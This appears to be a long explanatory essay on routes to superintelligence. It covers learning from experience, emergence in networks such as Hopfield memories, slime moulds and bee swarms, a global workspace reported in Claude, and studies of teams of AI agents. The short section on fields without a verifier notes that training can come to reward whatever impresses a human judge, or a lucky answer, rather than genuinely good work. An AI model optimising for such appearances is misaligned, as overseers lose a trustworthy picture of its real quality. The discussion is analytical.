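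Learning from experience is most attractive where human knowledge runs out, because a system that can run its own experiments can learn things nobody has written down. It can also use the result to try again. Yue and colleagues have doubts about current methods, but they think this kind of repeated interaction might take models beyond what they learned in pretraining. In their experiments, the model gave one answer, received one score and had no chance to revise.

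### Fields without a verifier

The method requires a way to score attempts, and many fields have nothing like a proof checker. No program can determine whether a novel is good or a foreign policy is wise. Developers can use human ratings instead, but then human judgement sets the target again.

People can often recognise good work that they couldn't have produced. A reader who can reliably tell the better of two stories can therefore help train a writer who is better than the reader. But once the reader can no longer tell which story is better, training rewards whatever impresses the reader, which may not be good writing.

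Many mathematics verifiers check only the final answer, so they reward a lucky guess as much as a sound argument. Yue and colleagues examined a trained model's correct answers to six very hard competition problems and found valid reasoning for only four. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) concludes that the quality of the reward signal and of the base model matters more than the choice of training algorithm.

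Experiments can check a model's answers in the natural sciences, but Kelly's point about ageing research applies to them. A model that needs a million scored attempts can get them overnight in Go, but not from living cells. Progress through learning from results is therefore likely to stay fastest in mathematics, programming and games, and to make AI's abilities more uneven.

### Who chooses the goal

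People also decide what these systems should pursue. DeepMind set winning at Go as AlphaGo Zero's goal, and the system had no way to choose a different game. That matters for the origin claim, since the goal came from people even though the moves did not. It doesn't support the ceiling claim, because choosing someone's goal doesn't limit how well they can achieve it. A child whose parent chose piano lessons for them may come to play far better than the parent.

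Choosing good problems is also part of intelligence, especially in science. A machine that could solve any problem but never find one worth solving would be behind good scientists in that respect. It might still count as a superintelligence under Bostrom's definition, which allows a few exceptions.

### Models that stop learning

A more serious limitation is that a language model's weights normally stay fixed after release. The model can use what a person tells it during a conversation, but the conversation doesn't change the weights. In remarks that The Week reported in the summer of 2026, Bostrom compared working with current AI to working with "a brilliant and extremely well-educated recruit" for whom it is "always their first day at the job". He said that AI still lacked continual learning, the ability to keep learning while in use.

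Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney, whom The Week also quotes, call AI "hopeless" at some tasks that any child can do. Learning from yesterday's mistakes without help from a team of engineers is a good example.

A model with fixed weights can still be superhuman at a stable task. AlphaGo Zero had finished training before its final match against AlphaGo Master, which it won by 89 games to 11. Fixed weights are a greater limitation in a job where the rules, colleagues and problems keep changing. Saved notes can partly make up for this, as they did in the ARC-AGI-3 games, but reading notes about a skill is often a poor substitute for practising it.

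Developers could instead retrain a model regularly on what its copies have done at work. They would need a way to score that work, so they would again face the problem of verifiers. They would also have to stop new training from damaging old skills. Cai and colleagues note that models can forget earlier knowledge and reasoning skills when developers add new training without controlling the mix of material. In the invented algebra experiments, Wang and colleagues saw that after only 100 training steps, some models had improved at some operations but got worse at others they had already mastered.

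## How networks of simple parts come to solve problems

AlphaGo Zero and today's language models store what they learn in the weights of a neural network, and brains seem to store much of what they learn in the strengths of connections between neurons. A single artificial unit only adds up the signals that reach it, each multiplied by the weight of its connection, and passes on a number that depends on the total. Yet a network with enough of these units can beat the best Go players in the world.

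When a system has an ability that none of its parts has, researchers call it emergence. The term doesn't explain how the ability arises, but in a few cases the parts are simple enough to follow step by step.

### Ashby and his successors

In *Principles of the self-organizing system* (1962), the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby argued that ordinary machines make a kind of choice, which people associate with minds. Most states of a system are unstable, so a system that settles down moves from many possible states to a few. A marble can start anywhere in a bowl, but it ends up at the bottom. "Every machine, as it goes to equilibrium, performs the corresponding act of selection," Ashby wrote (quoted in Principia Cybernetica Web's *Principle of Self-Organization*). He concluded that any isolated system with fixed laws will in time develop "organisms" adapted to their surroundings.

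This claim is close to the strong form of the network view, but it goes too far. In the notes *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972*, the statistician Cosma Shalizi points out that some chaotic systems wander through nearly all their possible states and never settle. He also quotes Ashby's own qualification that life and intelligence in such a system may be present only "in the zero degree".

Ashby also denied that a machine can improve its own organisation. By organisation he meant the rule that determines a system's next state from its present one. If that rule changes, either something outside the machine changed it or the change was part of a larger, fixed rule. *More on self-organisation varieties* quotes his conclusion that a machine can only appear to organise itself, and only when coupled to another machine. Heinz von Foerster, another early cyberneticist, held that an organism organises itself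 only together with its environment, according to Principia Cybernetica Web's *Self-Organizing System*.

Ashby's homeostat had a few essential variables that needed to stay within safe limits. Whenever one of them left those limits, a higher level of the machine randomly reset the connections of the lower level. The machine kept settings that worked and discarded the others, much as evolution does with mutations.

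Vinge was less consistent about what makes a network intelligent. He wrote in *The Coming Technological Singularity* that once computers were inside enough everyday objects, it might seem as if all our artefacts had suddenly woken up. But he also described a future in which hardware becomes extremely powerful but nothing ever wakes up, because people fail to automate the design work needed to use it.

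Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a researcher at Google, argues in *What Is Intelligence?* (2025) that life and intelligence are both forms of computation. In an experiment reported in *Computational Life* (2024), he and his colleagues generated 131,072 random programs of 64 bytes each, then repeatedly picked two, joined them, ran the result and split it back into two. The programs could overwrite themselves and each other, and nobody scored them. In many runs, programs that copied themselves appeared and took over.

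Order arose here from a random start, without anyone setting a goal. But once a program can copy itself, better copiers become more common, which is selection. The experiment therefore fits the moderate form at least as well as the strong one. The winning programs were also good at copying rather than at solving problems in general.

Michael Levin, a biologist at Tufts University, is closer to the strong form. In *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* (2022), he treats cognition as a matter of degree that extends to single cells and tissues, and he wants experiments to determine how much cognition a system has. One of his tests is what it takes to change the system's behaviour. People have to take a mechanical clock apart to change what it does, but they can turn the dial on a thermostat, reward a dog or give a person reasons. A road network is in the same category as the clock by this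 test.

### A memory that no unit holds

In 1982 the physicist John Hopfield described a network that can restore a damaged memory. Each of its units has the value 1 or −1 and is connected to every other unit. A network of four units is small enough to work through by hand.

A network of four units can store the pattern (1, 1, −1, −1) by giving each connection a weight equal to the product of the values of the two units it joins. Units 1 and 2 have the same value, as do units 3 and 4, so the weight between the units in each pair is 1. The other four pairs have opposite values, so their weights are −1.

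Now start from a damaged copy in which unit 2 is wrong: (1, −1, −1, −1). The units take turns to update. Each one adds up the values of the others, multiplied by the weights, and takes the value 1 if the total is positive or −1 if it is negative. For unit 2, the total is

(1 × 1) + (−1 × −1) + (−1 × −1) = 3

so it flips to 1, which restores the pattern. The totals for units 1, 3 and 4 in the damaged copy are 1, −1 and −1. Those already match the units' values, so only unit 2 changes, whichever unit goes first.

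Hopfield showed why such a network always settles down. He defined a quantity called energy:

E = −Σ wᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ, summed over every pair of units once

- wᵢⱼ is the weight between units *i* and *j*.
- sᵢ and sⱼ are the current values of those two units.

In the damaged copy, three pairs fit their weights and three do not, so the energy is 0. After unit 2 flips, all six pairs fit and the energy is −6. A flip always lowers the energy by twice the size of the unit's total, here 2 × 3 = 6. Because the network has a limited number of states, its energy can't keep falling forever, so the flips must stop. The network settles like Ashby's marble, except that the rule for setting the weights has put the bottom of the bowl where someone wanted it.

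No single unit holds the memory. Unit 2 has only its own value and the signals that reach it. Even if someone cut the connection between units 1 and 2, unit 2's total would still be 2, and the unit would still flip to the right value.

If too many units are wrong, the network may not recover the pattern. From (−1, −1, −1, −1), where two of the four units are wrong, it recovers the pattern if unit 1 or 2 is updated first. If unit 3 or 4 is updated first, it settles on the mirror image, (−1, −1, 1, 1), which has the same low energy.

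A network can store several patterns if the weights for each are added together, but the patterns interfere with one another. Hopfield's simulations suggested a limit of about 0.15 patterns per unit, and the physicists Daniel Amit, Hanoch Gutfreund and Haim Sompolinsky later calculated a limit of about 0.138 for random patterns. A network of 1,000 units has almost half a million connections but can hold only about 138 such patterns. Adding many more makes recall break down for all of them. The network can also settle on blends of stored patterns, which are new in a sense, but nothing steers it toward useful ones.

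### A slime mould and a power grid

The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* is a single large cell with no neurons. It spreads as a network of tubes that carry fluid between its food sources. In *Rules for Biologically Inspired Adaptive Network Design* (2010), Atsushi Tero and colleagues placed one at the position of Tokyo on a small map of the region, with food at 36 surrounding towns. In some trials they shone light on areas that represented mountains and water, because the mould avoids light.

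The mould spread across the map, then withdrew most of its tubes. After about a day, the remaining network was similar to the real railway in total length and in the typical distance between places. But losing one link would cut off part of the railway only about 4% of the time, compared with about 14% for the moulds that grew under the light.

Tero and colleagues could produce similar networks on a computer with two rules:

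flow = (conductance ÷ length) × pressure difference

rate of change of conductance = f(flow) − conductance

Conductance measures how easily fluid passes through a tube, and the function f rises with the flow. Tubes that carry a lot of fluid widen, and the rest shrink.

Suppose two tubes join the same two pieces of food, and one is twice as long as the other. If they start with the same conductance, the short tube carries two-thirds of the flow. In the simplest version of the second rule, each tube's conductance adjusts to equal its flow. The short tube then carries four-fifths of the flow in the next round, eight-ninths in the one after, and 99.9% by the tenth, although no part of the mould has compared the two routes. In the full model, some spare routes stay open because the demand for flow keeps moving between places.

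The first rule has the same form as Ohm's law, so the current in a power grid obeys it too. If two power lines differed only in length, the shorter would carry two-thirds of the current on the first day and two-thirds ten years later. Power lines don't become thicker because people use them. Engineers have to notice the demand and build new ones, so the adaptation happens in the engineers. (Grids do have automatic controls that keep their frequency steady, but engineers designed those as well.)

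### How a swarm picks a nest

When a honeybee colony splits, thousands of bees hang from a branch while a few hundred scouts look for a new home. In a 2001 study on an island off Maine with few natural nest sites, Thomas Seeley and Susannah Buhrman tested how well swarms choose. They offered each swarm five nest boxes, one of a good size and four that were too small. In four of five trials, the swarm chose the good one.

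A scout that finds a promising site returns to the swarm and performs a dance that tells other scouts where it is. She repeats the dance more times for a better site. After each further visit, she performs about 15 fewer repetitions. If she starts with 90 repetitions for a good site and 30 for a poor one, she performs 90 + 75 + 60 + 45 + 30 + 15 = 315 in total for the good site and 30 + 15 = 45 for the poor one. A threefold difference in the first dance becomes a sevenfold difference in the total. The scouts she recruits then visit the site and dance for it themselves, so the good site's lead grows.

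Scouts also head-butt bees that are dancing for rival sites, which makes those bees stop dancing sooner. Once twenty or thirty scouts are at one site together, they start preparing the swarm to fly. Most scouts have visited only one site, so the swarm compares sites that very few of its members have compared themselves.

Each bee is more complex than one of Hopfield's units, since it can judge the size of a hollow and remember the way home. But the example shows that the adjustable connections in a network need not be physical, since here they consist of the number of scouts currently promoting each site.

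### What a network needs besides connections

Random networks are a good test of whether any network can solve problems. Stuart Kauffman, a biologist whom Ashby influenced, studied networks of on-or-off switches in which each switch responds to a few others according to a random rule. A network of 100 switches has about 10³⁰ possible states. If each switch has two inputs, the network usually settles into a repeating cycle that includes only a tiny fraction of those states. Ashby would count this as selection, but the network has no task, so no cycle is better than any other.

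Random structure can be useful to something that learns. In *Pattern Recognition in a Bucket* (2003), Chrisantha Fernando and Sampsa Sojakka converted recordings of the spoken words "zero" and "one" into waves in a bucket of water. They then trained a very simple network to identify the word from pictures of the water's surface. The waves spread the sound out into patterns that were easier to separate. The water itself did not learn, so the system needed the trained network to recognize the words.

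The successful cases have three things in common that the failures lack: something adjustable, feedback or selection to guide the adjustment, and a task.

| System | What can change | What guides the change | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopfield network | Weights | The patterns someone stores | Restoring a damaged pattern |
| Slime mould | Width of tubes | Flow of fluid | Connecting sources of food |
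| Honeybee swarm | Number of scouts for each site | Dances, butting and head counts | Choosing a nest |
| Language model | Weights | Scores during training | Predicting text, then whatever developers reward |
| Power lines without engineers | Nothing | Nothing | Carrying current, which people chose |
| Random switches | State, but not the rules | Nothing | None |

These three conditions are not enough for much intelligence, since a central heating system with a thermostat meets them all. Intelligence also depends heavily on how much can change and how informative the feedback is.

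Suppose a machine has 20 on-off switches and only one combination works. If it resets all of them at random and the only feedback is whether the whole combination works, it will need about a million tries on average. If the feedback also shows which switches are right, the machine can keep those and reset only the others, which takes fewer than six tries on average. With 1,000 switches, the second method takes about eleven tries, while the first takes about 10^301, too many for any machine to complete.

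The homeostat was closer to the first method, while modern training is closer to the second because it corrects each weight separately. Correcting weights separately is a large part of why developers can train very large networks.

### Whether more neurons are enough

Animals with more neurons are not always cleverer, so intelligence must depend on more than the size of a network. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel made comparisons of neuron numbers much more reliable by dissolving brain tissue into a uniform soup and counting the cell nuclei in samples. The cortex, the folded outer part of a mammal's brain, does much of the animal's planning and reasoning, and birds have a structure with a similar role. The figures below are rounded.

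| Animal | Neurons in the whole brain | Neurons in the cortex or its equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Honeybee | 1 million | No cortex |
| Raven | 2 billion | 1.2 billion |
| Human | 86 billion | 16 billion |
| African elephant | 257 billion | 5.6 billion |
| Long-finned pilot whale | No comparable count | 37 billion |

An elephant has three times as many neurons as a person, but almost all of them are in the cerebellum, which helps to control movement. People have more neurons in the cortex than elephants do, but fewer than pilot whales. Researchers estimated the whale's count by a different method, which gives about 20 billion cortical neurons for humans, so the real gap may be smaller. People may also underrate whales, since most intelligence tests suit animals with hands. Even so, nobody has found evidence that pilot whales reason better than we do.

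At the other end of the table, ravens have done about as well as apes in some tests of planning, with a brain that weighs around 15 grams. Among humans, a 2015 analysis by Jakob Pietschnig and colleagues found a correlation of 0.24 between brain volume and IQ scores, so volume accounts for only about 6% of the variation in scores (0.24²).

Size helps when the design and training stay the same. Under Hopfield's capacity limit, for example, a network with twice as many units can hold twice as many patterns. But the extra units help only if the learning process uses them well.

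### A workspace that nobody designed

Learning can also produce structure that the builders did not plan. According to global workspace theory, a leading theory of human consciousness, the brain consists of many specialised systems that work largely in isolation. A small amount of information at a time enters a shared workspace, where all the systems can use it, and the person can then talk about it and reason with it.

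*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, July 2026) reported something similar inside Claude. Anthropic wrote in *A global workspace in language models* (2026) that it did not design or program this structure, which emerged during training.

The researchers looked for internal activity that Claude is ready to put into words. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and the activity in the last layer determines the next word. For each earlier layer, they calculated

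J = average of ∂(activity in the last layer) / ∂(activity in this layer)

The fraction measures how much a small change in one layer would alter the last layer, at the same point in the text or later. The researchers averaged it over a thousand passages. A pattern of activity might make Claude say "spider" in one passage by accident, but a pattern that tends to do so across many passages probably represents the idea of a spider. They call the collection of such patterns the J-space.

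They then tested whether Claude uses these patterns to think. Claude answered 8 when asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The pattern for "spider" appeared before it answered, although the word is in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced that pattern with the one for "ant", Claude answered 6. In another test, they replaced the pattern for "France" with the one for "China" while Claude was answering questions about the country's capital, language, continent and currency. All four answers changed to match China, so they evidently drew on a shared representation.

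The J-space accounts for less than a tenth of Claude's internal activity. When researchers removed the J-space's strongest contents, Claude still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but its success at multi-step reasoning fell almost to zero.

At Anthropic's invitation, neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the theory, commented on the finding in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026) and called it a landmark. They note that nothing in the model's initial design or training explicitly calls for a workspace, and they think it appears because it is useful for flexible planning. Outsiders can check at least part of the method, since Anthropic released its code, and the explainer *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model.

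Gurnee and colleagues note limits to the comparison with brains. Claude has no clearly separate specialised systems, and information passes through its layers once instead of circulating in loops. It is also unclear whether ideas compete to enter the J-space as sharply as they seem to in people. The method is approximate and mainly finds ideas that fit into a single token. They take no position on whether Claude has any experiences.

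The size of the workspace is poor evidence for a mind above the human level. The workspace can hold about 25 concepts at once, while most estimates for human working memory are three or four items. But Dehaene and Naccache point out that many of the 25 overlap, and later analyses found only about six coherent ideas across all the layers.

The workspace is good evidence for the moderate form of the network view. It was already present after pretraining, so learning to predict text was enough to produce it. Claude probably didn't copy it directly from people, because text records what people wrote, not how their brains pass information around. A shared format is useful to any system that has to use the result of one step in many possible next steps, which may be why brains and language models both developed one.

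### The argument that brains are not computers

Jobst Landgrebe, an AI entrepreneur, and the philosopher Barry Smith reject the idea that a computer could do what a brain does. In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), they argue that a brain is a complex system whose parts and boundaries keep changing. Energy from outside drives it, and tiny differences within it can grow into large ones. They think no mathematical model can predict such a system well enough for engineers to build one.

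Simon (2024), in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*, reconstructs two arguments from their work. The wording is his, and Landgrebe and Smith do not accept it as theirs. He calls one the coping argument:

1. Computers cannot model certain complex systems well enough to make reliable predictions about them.
2. People cope with such systems.
3. If brains were computers, people could cope only by modelling some of these systems that well.
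4. Therefore, brains are not computers.

Simon accepts the first premise for the sake of argument and replies that "cope" is ambiguous. If it means doing as well as someone who had a reliable model, people don't cope. They don't know whether it will rain on their street at 3 p.m. a month from now, so they pack both an umbrella and suntan lotion. If "cope" means getting by like this, the third premise is unsupported, because a computer can follow rules of thumb too.

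The other argument is that the brain is not a computer, because it is itself one of these complex systems and so no computer can emulate it accurately. Simon answers that predicting a particular brain is different from building something of the same general kind. Forecasters can't say exactly which houses a hurricane will hit, but they can simulate a storm that behaves like one. His other example is the SP-1200, a 1980s drum machine that hip-hop producers used to make music even though it couldn't reproduce a human drummer's fine timing.

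Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, adds that Landgrebe and Smith show at most that the task is impossible in practice with today's mathematics. The blog post *Considering Counterarguments on the Singularity* objects that people often build things without understanding how they work. One reader replied that this misses the point because a trained model needs data that represent the situations it will meet, and human life keeps producing situations unlike any before.

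That version is harder to answer, and it fits the fact that models with fixed weights have trouble changing jobs. But it describes a difference of degree. GPT-6 Astra did well on many ARC-AGI-3 games whose rules it had to discover, and people also do badly when a situation differs enough from what they know. The workspace in Claude is a further problem for Landgrebe and Smith, because engineers had no model of it in advance, only a way to score predictions and a procedure for adjusting weights. To rule out machine intelligence, Landgrebe and Smith would have to show that no such procedure can produce it.

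Simon also remarks that a hurricane is complex and chaotic but short-lived, so complexity alone can't explain how people survive. The example counts against the strong form of the network view too, because a hurricane has many parts but they learn nothing.

### Why nothing stops at the human level

Only the moderate form passes these tests. It requires adjustable parts, feedback and a task, none of which is tied to the human level of intelligence. Humans evolved to have about 86 billion neurons under limits that have little to do with thinking. A brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy at rest, and a baby's head has to fit through its mother's pelvis. Data centres have limits on power and cooling, but these are far looser. The best possible network is therefore unlikely to be one that fits inside a human skull.

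This is a reason to think that better networks are possible, but not that anyone will find one. Simon similarly concludes only that, even if there are upper bounds on what any computational mind can do, some such minds could outperform us at a wide range of tasks, as we outperform chimpanzees.

In *What is an intelligent machine?* (1961), Ashby measured intelligence by the power to select appropriately. He argued that neither people nor computers can select better than chance without receiving and processing information, a limit that applies to every network. A network with more units than a brain could therefore still end up worse than a person at most things if it learns from poor feedback. But this limit would not hold a network to the human level if it got better feedback than people do and could use it.

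## Groups of people and groups of AI agents

Bostrom's collective superintelligence could arise without any single mind improving, for example from a million copies of one human-level mind. But a million copies achieve more than one only if they can add to each other's work. Researchers have studied this in people for much longer than in AI.

### Culture as a collective brain

The psychologist Michael Muthukrishna and the anthropologist Joseph Henrich argued in 2016 that human societies work as "collective brains". In their view, inventions come from populations of people learning from one another, and lone geniuses matter much less than we tend to think. *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* compares inventors to neurons, since an innovation no more depends on a particular inventor than a thought does on a particular neuron.

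Many inventions combine existing ideas. Gutenberg's printing press, for example, combined movable type with the kind of screw press that people already used to make wine. A society with 10 ideas has 45 pairs to try, while one with 100 ideas has 4,950. Most pairs are useless, but the larger society has 110 times as many chances to find a useful one, as long as people hear about each other's ideas.

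People can also improve a technology without understanding it. In a 2019 experiment by Maxime Derex and colleagues, people took turns adjusting the weights on a wheel to make it roll down a track faster, and each person saw the previous person's last attempts. The wheels got faster, but people's understanding of why did not improve.

A group can know more than any of its members. *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture* discusses knowledge that exists only in the group. Most modern technology depends on such knowledge, since no one person could make a phone from raw materials. Living in groups may also have shaped individual brains. According to *Animal and human innovation*, Muthukrishna and Henrich think our brains became so large partly through feedback between social life and culture.

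But a newly assembled group may be no smarter than its members. The collective brain developed over thousands of years, during which people could drop the tools and methods that failed, and a new group hasn't been through that selection.

### Whether some groups are smarter than others

In 2010 Anita Woolley and colleagues looked for a group version of Spearman's *g*. They gave 192 small groups a range of tasks, such as brainstorming and solving puzzles, and found that groups that did well on one tended to do well on the others. A single factor, which they called *c*, explained about 43% of the differences in performance. *Reading the Mind in the Eyes or Reading between the Lines?* notes that the equivalent figure for individuals is usually 30–50%.

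*A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks* reports that *c* also predicted how well groups did on a separate task, with a correlation of 0.52 for computer checkers and 0.28 for architectural design. Groups scored higher if their members were good at reading emotions and shared speaking turns equally. The members' average intelligence correlated only weakly with the group's score (0.15).

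The evidence that a group's intelligence depends so little on its members' intelligence has not held up well. In *g versus c*, Rowe, Hattie and Hester (2021) found that every attempt by Woolley and her collaborators to reproduce the factor had succeeded, while every independent attempt had failed at least in part. Bates and Gupta, who ran three of the independent studies, concluded that members' IQ explained about 80% of the differences between groups. The test of reading emotions is also doubtful, because most people score near the top.

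When Rowe and colleagues pooled the available data, *c* had a correlation of 0.26 with performance on other tasks, so it accounted for about 7% of the variation. Members' average IQ had a correlation of 0.06, which seems to favour Woolley, but that figure came from only five samples, and earlier meta-analyses had put it at 0.28. According to *High-performing teams*, another review found that *c* applies only to well-structured tasks, such as logical puzzles, not to tasks that involve planning or conflict.

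Even if *c* is real, it compares groups with other groups. A group could score higher than every other group and still do worse than its best member would have done alone.

### If human intelligence is already collective

In *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point*, Rodriguez Louro and Rodger (2026) argue against the idea of superintelligence on the grounds that human thought is collective. They point out that tests compare AI with individuals, although no scientist works alone and language took many generations to develop. They call the comparison a category error because AI systems do not cooperate or take part in shared moral reasoning. They add that AI learns from a narrow slice of humanity, since around 80% of online content is in just ten languages.

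This changes what AI would have to surpass. Proving theorems better than every mathematician would not be enough to surpass mathematics as a whole, which also includes journals, teaching and arguments over which problems matter. Bostrom's definition of collective superintelligence already allows for this, because it requires a system to far outperform any existing organisation as well as any existing mind.

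But the comparison still makes sense under the higher standard. We can ask whether a group of AI systems does better science than a research institute, just as we can compare two institutes. It also seems unfair to count the collective brain only in humans' favor, because language models rely on centuries of other people's work just as physicists do. Rodriguez Louro and Rodger are right that nobody should infer from exam results that AI has surpassed humanity, but we can test whether AI systems can cooperate.

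### Teams of AI agents

An AI agent is a language model that works in steps, using tools such as a web browser and responding to what they return. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with four kinds of team:

- Independent agents work alone, and a program joins their results together without checking them.
- Centralised agents report to a coordinator, which divides up the work and checks it.
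- Decentralised agents discuss the problem with each other until they agree.
- Hybrid teams have a coordinator, but the agents can also talk among themselves.

They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six kinds of task, with the same tools and instructions. Teams had to share roughly the same total computing budget that a single agent had to itself. These are the changes in average success, relative to a single agent:

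| Task | Worst kind of team | Best kind of team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +57% | +81% |
| Web research | −35% | +9% |
| Office tasks | −11% | +6% |
| Command-line tasks | −19% | +2% |
| Fixing software | −15% | −2% |
| Crafting items in Minecraft | −70% | −39% |

On average, teams did 0.3% worse than single agents, but the difference varied greatly between tasks. Financial analysis is easy to divide, because one agent can read company filings while another reads the news. Crafting an item in Minecraft is harder to divide, because it often takes only three steps, each of which depends on the last. A single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and made the item. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, which every agent could already see, and used up its budget on messages.

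Teams also helped less when the single agent was already good. When the single agent's success rate was above about 45%, adding agents usually made the results worse. Kim, Gu and colleagues consider this their most robust finding, though they used only 20 problems each for the software and command-line tasks. The best models they tested, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are now more than a year old. Newer models may be better at working together, but they are also better alone, and it is hard to predict which will matter more.

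### Giving one agent the same budget

Many earlier studies reported that teams of AI agents did better than a single model, but often allowed the single model only one quick answer. A team of five that talks for three rounds produces about fifteen answers, so it might do better only because it has done more thinking.

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, compared single agents with five team designs, giving a single agent and a team the same number of thinking tokens. They tested four models on questions that require several facts in a row. Single agents matched or beat every team, except when the budget was 100 tokens, too few for either to reason usefully. With 500 tokens, the single agent averaged 39.0% and the debating team 38.0%.

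Tran and Kiela explain this with the data-processing inequality, which critics also use to argue that training cannot create information. The messages that a team's members write can't contain more information about the answer than the full material does, so a perfect reasoner would always prefer the full material. Real models, however, often overlook things in long or cluttered text. Tran and Kiela accept that a team could then do better, because splitting up the material may help its members notice what a single agent would miss.

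Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, re-examined nine studies to see how much their results depended on what teams were compared with. In 53 of the 123 cases where a team had beaten a single answer from one model, the team's lead disappeared once the model could answer several times and take a vote. Across all comparisons with voting or a matched budget, teams scored about 4 percentage points lower on average. Most of the nine studies were sceptical checks of claims about teams, so this average may be too pessimistic.

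In a 2025 study, one of the nine, Choi and colleagues separated the effect of discussion from that of extra answers. One model answering once was right 67.0% of the time. A simple vote among five copies' first answers, before they had read each other's, was right 74.7% of the time. After the copies debated, accuracy fell to 71.5%, so the gain over a single answer came from having five answers, and the discussion reduced it.

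### How discussion can make a group worse

Discussion helps when agents who are wrong learn from agents who are right, but it can also work the other way. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi describes this with a simple model. In each round, a wrong agent becomes right with probability *a*, and a right agent becomes wrong with probability *b*. The group's average accuracy then moves towards

p* = a / (a + b)

If *a* is 20% and *b* is 10%, accuracy moves towards 67% wherever it starts. A group that starts at 50% rises to 55% after one round, but one that starts at 80% falls to 76%. This may partly explain why teams hurt the agents that were already good, although the model assumes that *a* and *b* stay the same however many members are right.

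In his own experiment, five copies of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, debated questions from a general knowledge and reasoning test. They did about as well as a vote that used a similar amount of computing. But someone who trusted unanimous answers would have been misled far more often by the debaters, who were unanimous and wrong on 16.4% of questions, compared with 2.4% for five copies that answered separately.

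Discussion should be most useful when each member knows something different. In one test of this, five agents all received the same four facts, which pointed to a wrong answer, while six facts pointing to the right answer were divided among them. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly 92.5% of the time, but the five agents debating together did so only 18.2% of the time, below the 25% expected from guessing among the four options.

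The agents seldom shared what only they knew, and they went along with the majority. When the four other agents in its group agreed on the wrong answer, an agent abandoned that answer only 4.4% of the time. When the researcher replaced the other agents' messages with messages about different questions, agents in the same position abandoned the answer 63% of the time. Psychologists have found that groups of people also tend to discuss what everyone already knows. Larger models may do better than this one.

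*When Models Choose the Question* (2026) cites similar findings that larger populations of agents developed shared biases nobody had given them, and that agents generating scientific ideas settled on an answer too early when they communicated a lot.

### What a thousand copies are worth

Copies of one model have a further problem, which remains even if they never talk. They learned from the same text in the same way, so they tend to make the same mistakes. The effect on an average of their estimates is

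variance of the average = σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

- n is the number of estimates.
- σ² is the variance of a single estimate's error, a measure of how far off it tends to be.
- ρ is the correlation between the errors of any two estimates. It is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are identical.

The formula comes from adding up the errors. Each of the n errors contributes σ² to the variance of the total, and each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs contributes ρσ². Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average.

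Suppose engineers are estimating the cost of a bridge, and each is typically off by £10 million. If their errors are unrelated, the average of 100 estimates is typically off by £1 million. If the correlation between their errors is 0.5, the average is still typically off by about £7.1 million. Asking a million engineers would hardly help, because averaging, like voting, doesn't remove the errors they share.

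We can also work out how many unrelated estimates would be equally accurate:

| Correlation between errors | 10 copies are worth | 1,000 copies are worth | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1,000 | None |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

A thousand copies with a correlation of 0.5 are worth about two independent minds. Ten copies with a correlation of 0.1 are worth more, so a few different minds can be much more useful than many similar ones.

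Combining different models to reduce shared errors has had mixed results. When Sajjadi Mohammadabadi combined two models from different companies, their errors became less correlated, but voting was no more accurate. Kim, Gu and colleagues found that mixed teams with a coordinator scored 12.6 percentage points lower than teams of only the stronger model, while mixed teams that discussed the problem scored 2 points higher. A weaker partner makes more mistakes as well as different ones. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* reports that the mistakes of different models are becoming more similar as the models improve.

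The formula only covers averaging, however, and copies can be useful in other ways. If a verifier can recognise a correct proof, only one of a thousand copies needs to find it, even if the others all make the same mistake. Copies can also each do a different part of a job, as in the financial analysis. So a million copies of one model could still be a formidable workforce, even though averaging their judgments would help little.

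### Debate inside one model

Single models seem to do something similar to debating on their own, which is surprising given how badly teams of agents do at it. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026) examines the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two models trained to think before they answer, on 8,262 problems, and compares it with the reasoning of similar models without this training.

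The reasoning models' output was much more likely than their counterparts' to contain self-questioning, changes of perspective and reconciliation of conflicting views. Self-questioning appeared in DeepSeek-R1's reasoning about 35 percentage points more often than in its counterpart's, after the researchers adjusted for the length of the text. On a chemistry problem, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning contained repeated objections to its own suggestions, while the other model went straight to a wrong answer.

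This could be a mere habit of style, so the researchers also strengthened an internal pattern that goes with expressing surprise in conversation, and the model's accuracy improved. They then trained small models with reinforcement learning, and the models began to question themselves even though only correct answers and the right format were rewarded. Models first trained on dialogues improved faster than models first trained on monologues, especially early on.

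I think this is good evidence that checking and objecting help, but weaker evidence for a "society". Another language model decided what counted as a change of perspective, although its judgements agreed fairly well with a person's. When someone writes "wait, that's wrong" beside a calculation, we wouldn't normally say that a second person had joined in. The models had also read a vast number of human arguments during pretraining, and may have copied the form of an argument from those.

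The result also helps explain why single agents perform so well compared with teams. A single model can generate opposing arguments with access to all the material, so it gets some of the benefit of debate without having to compress that material into messages.

### Whether the next rise in intelligence will be social

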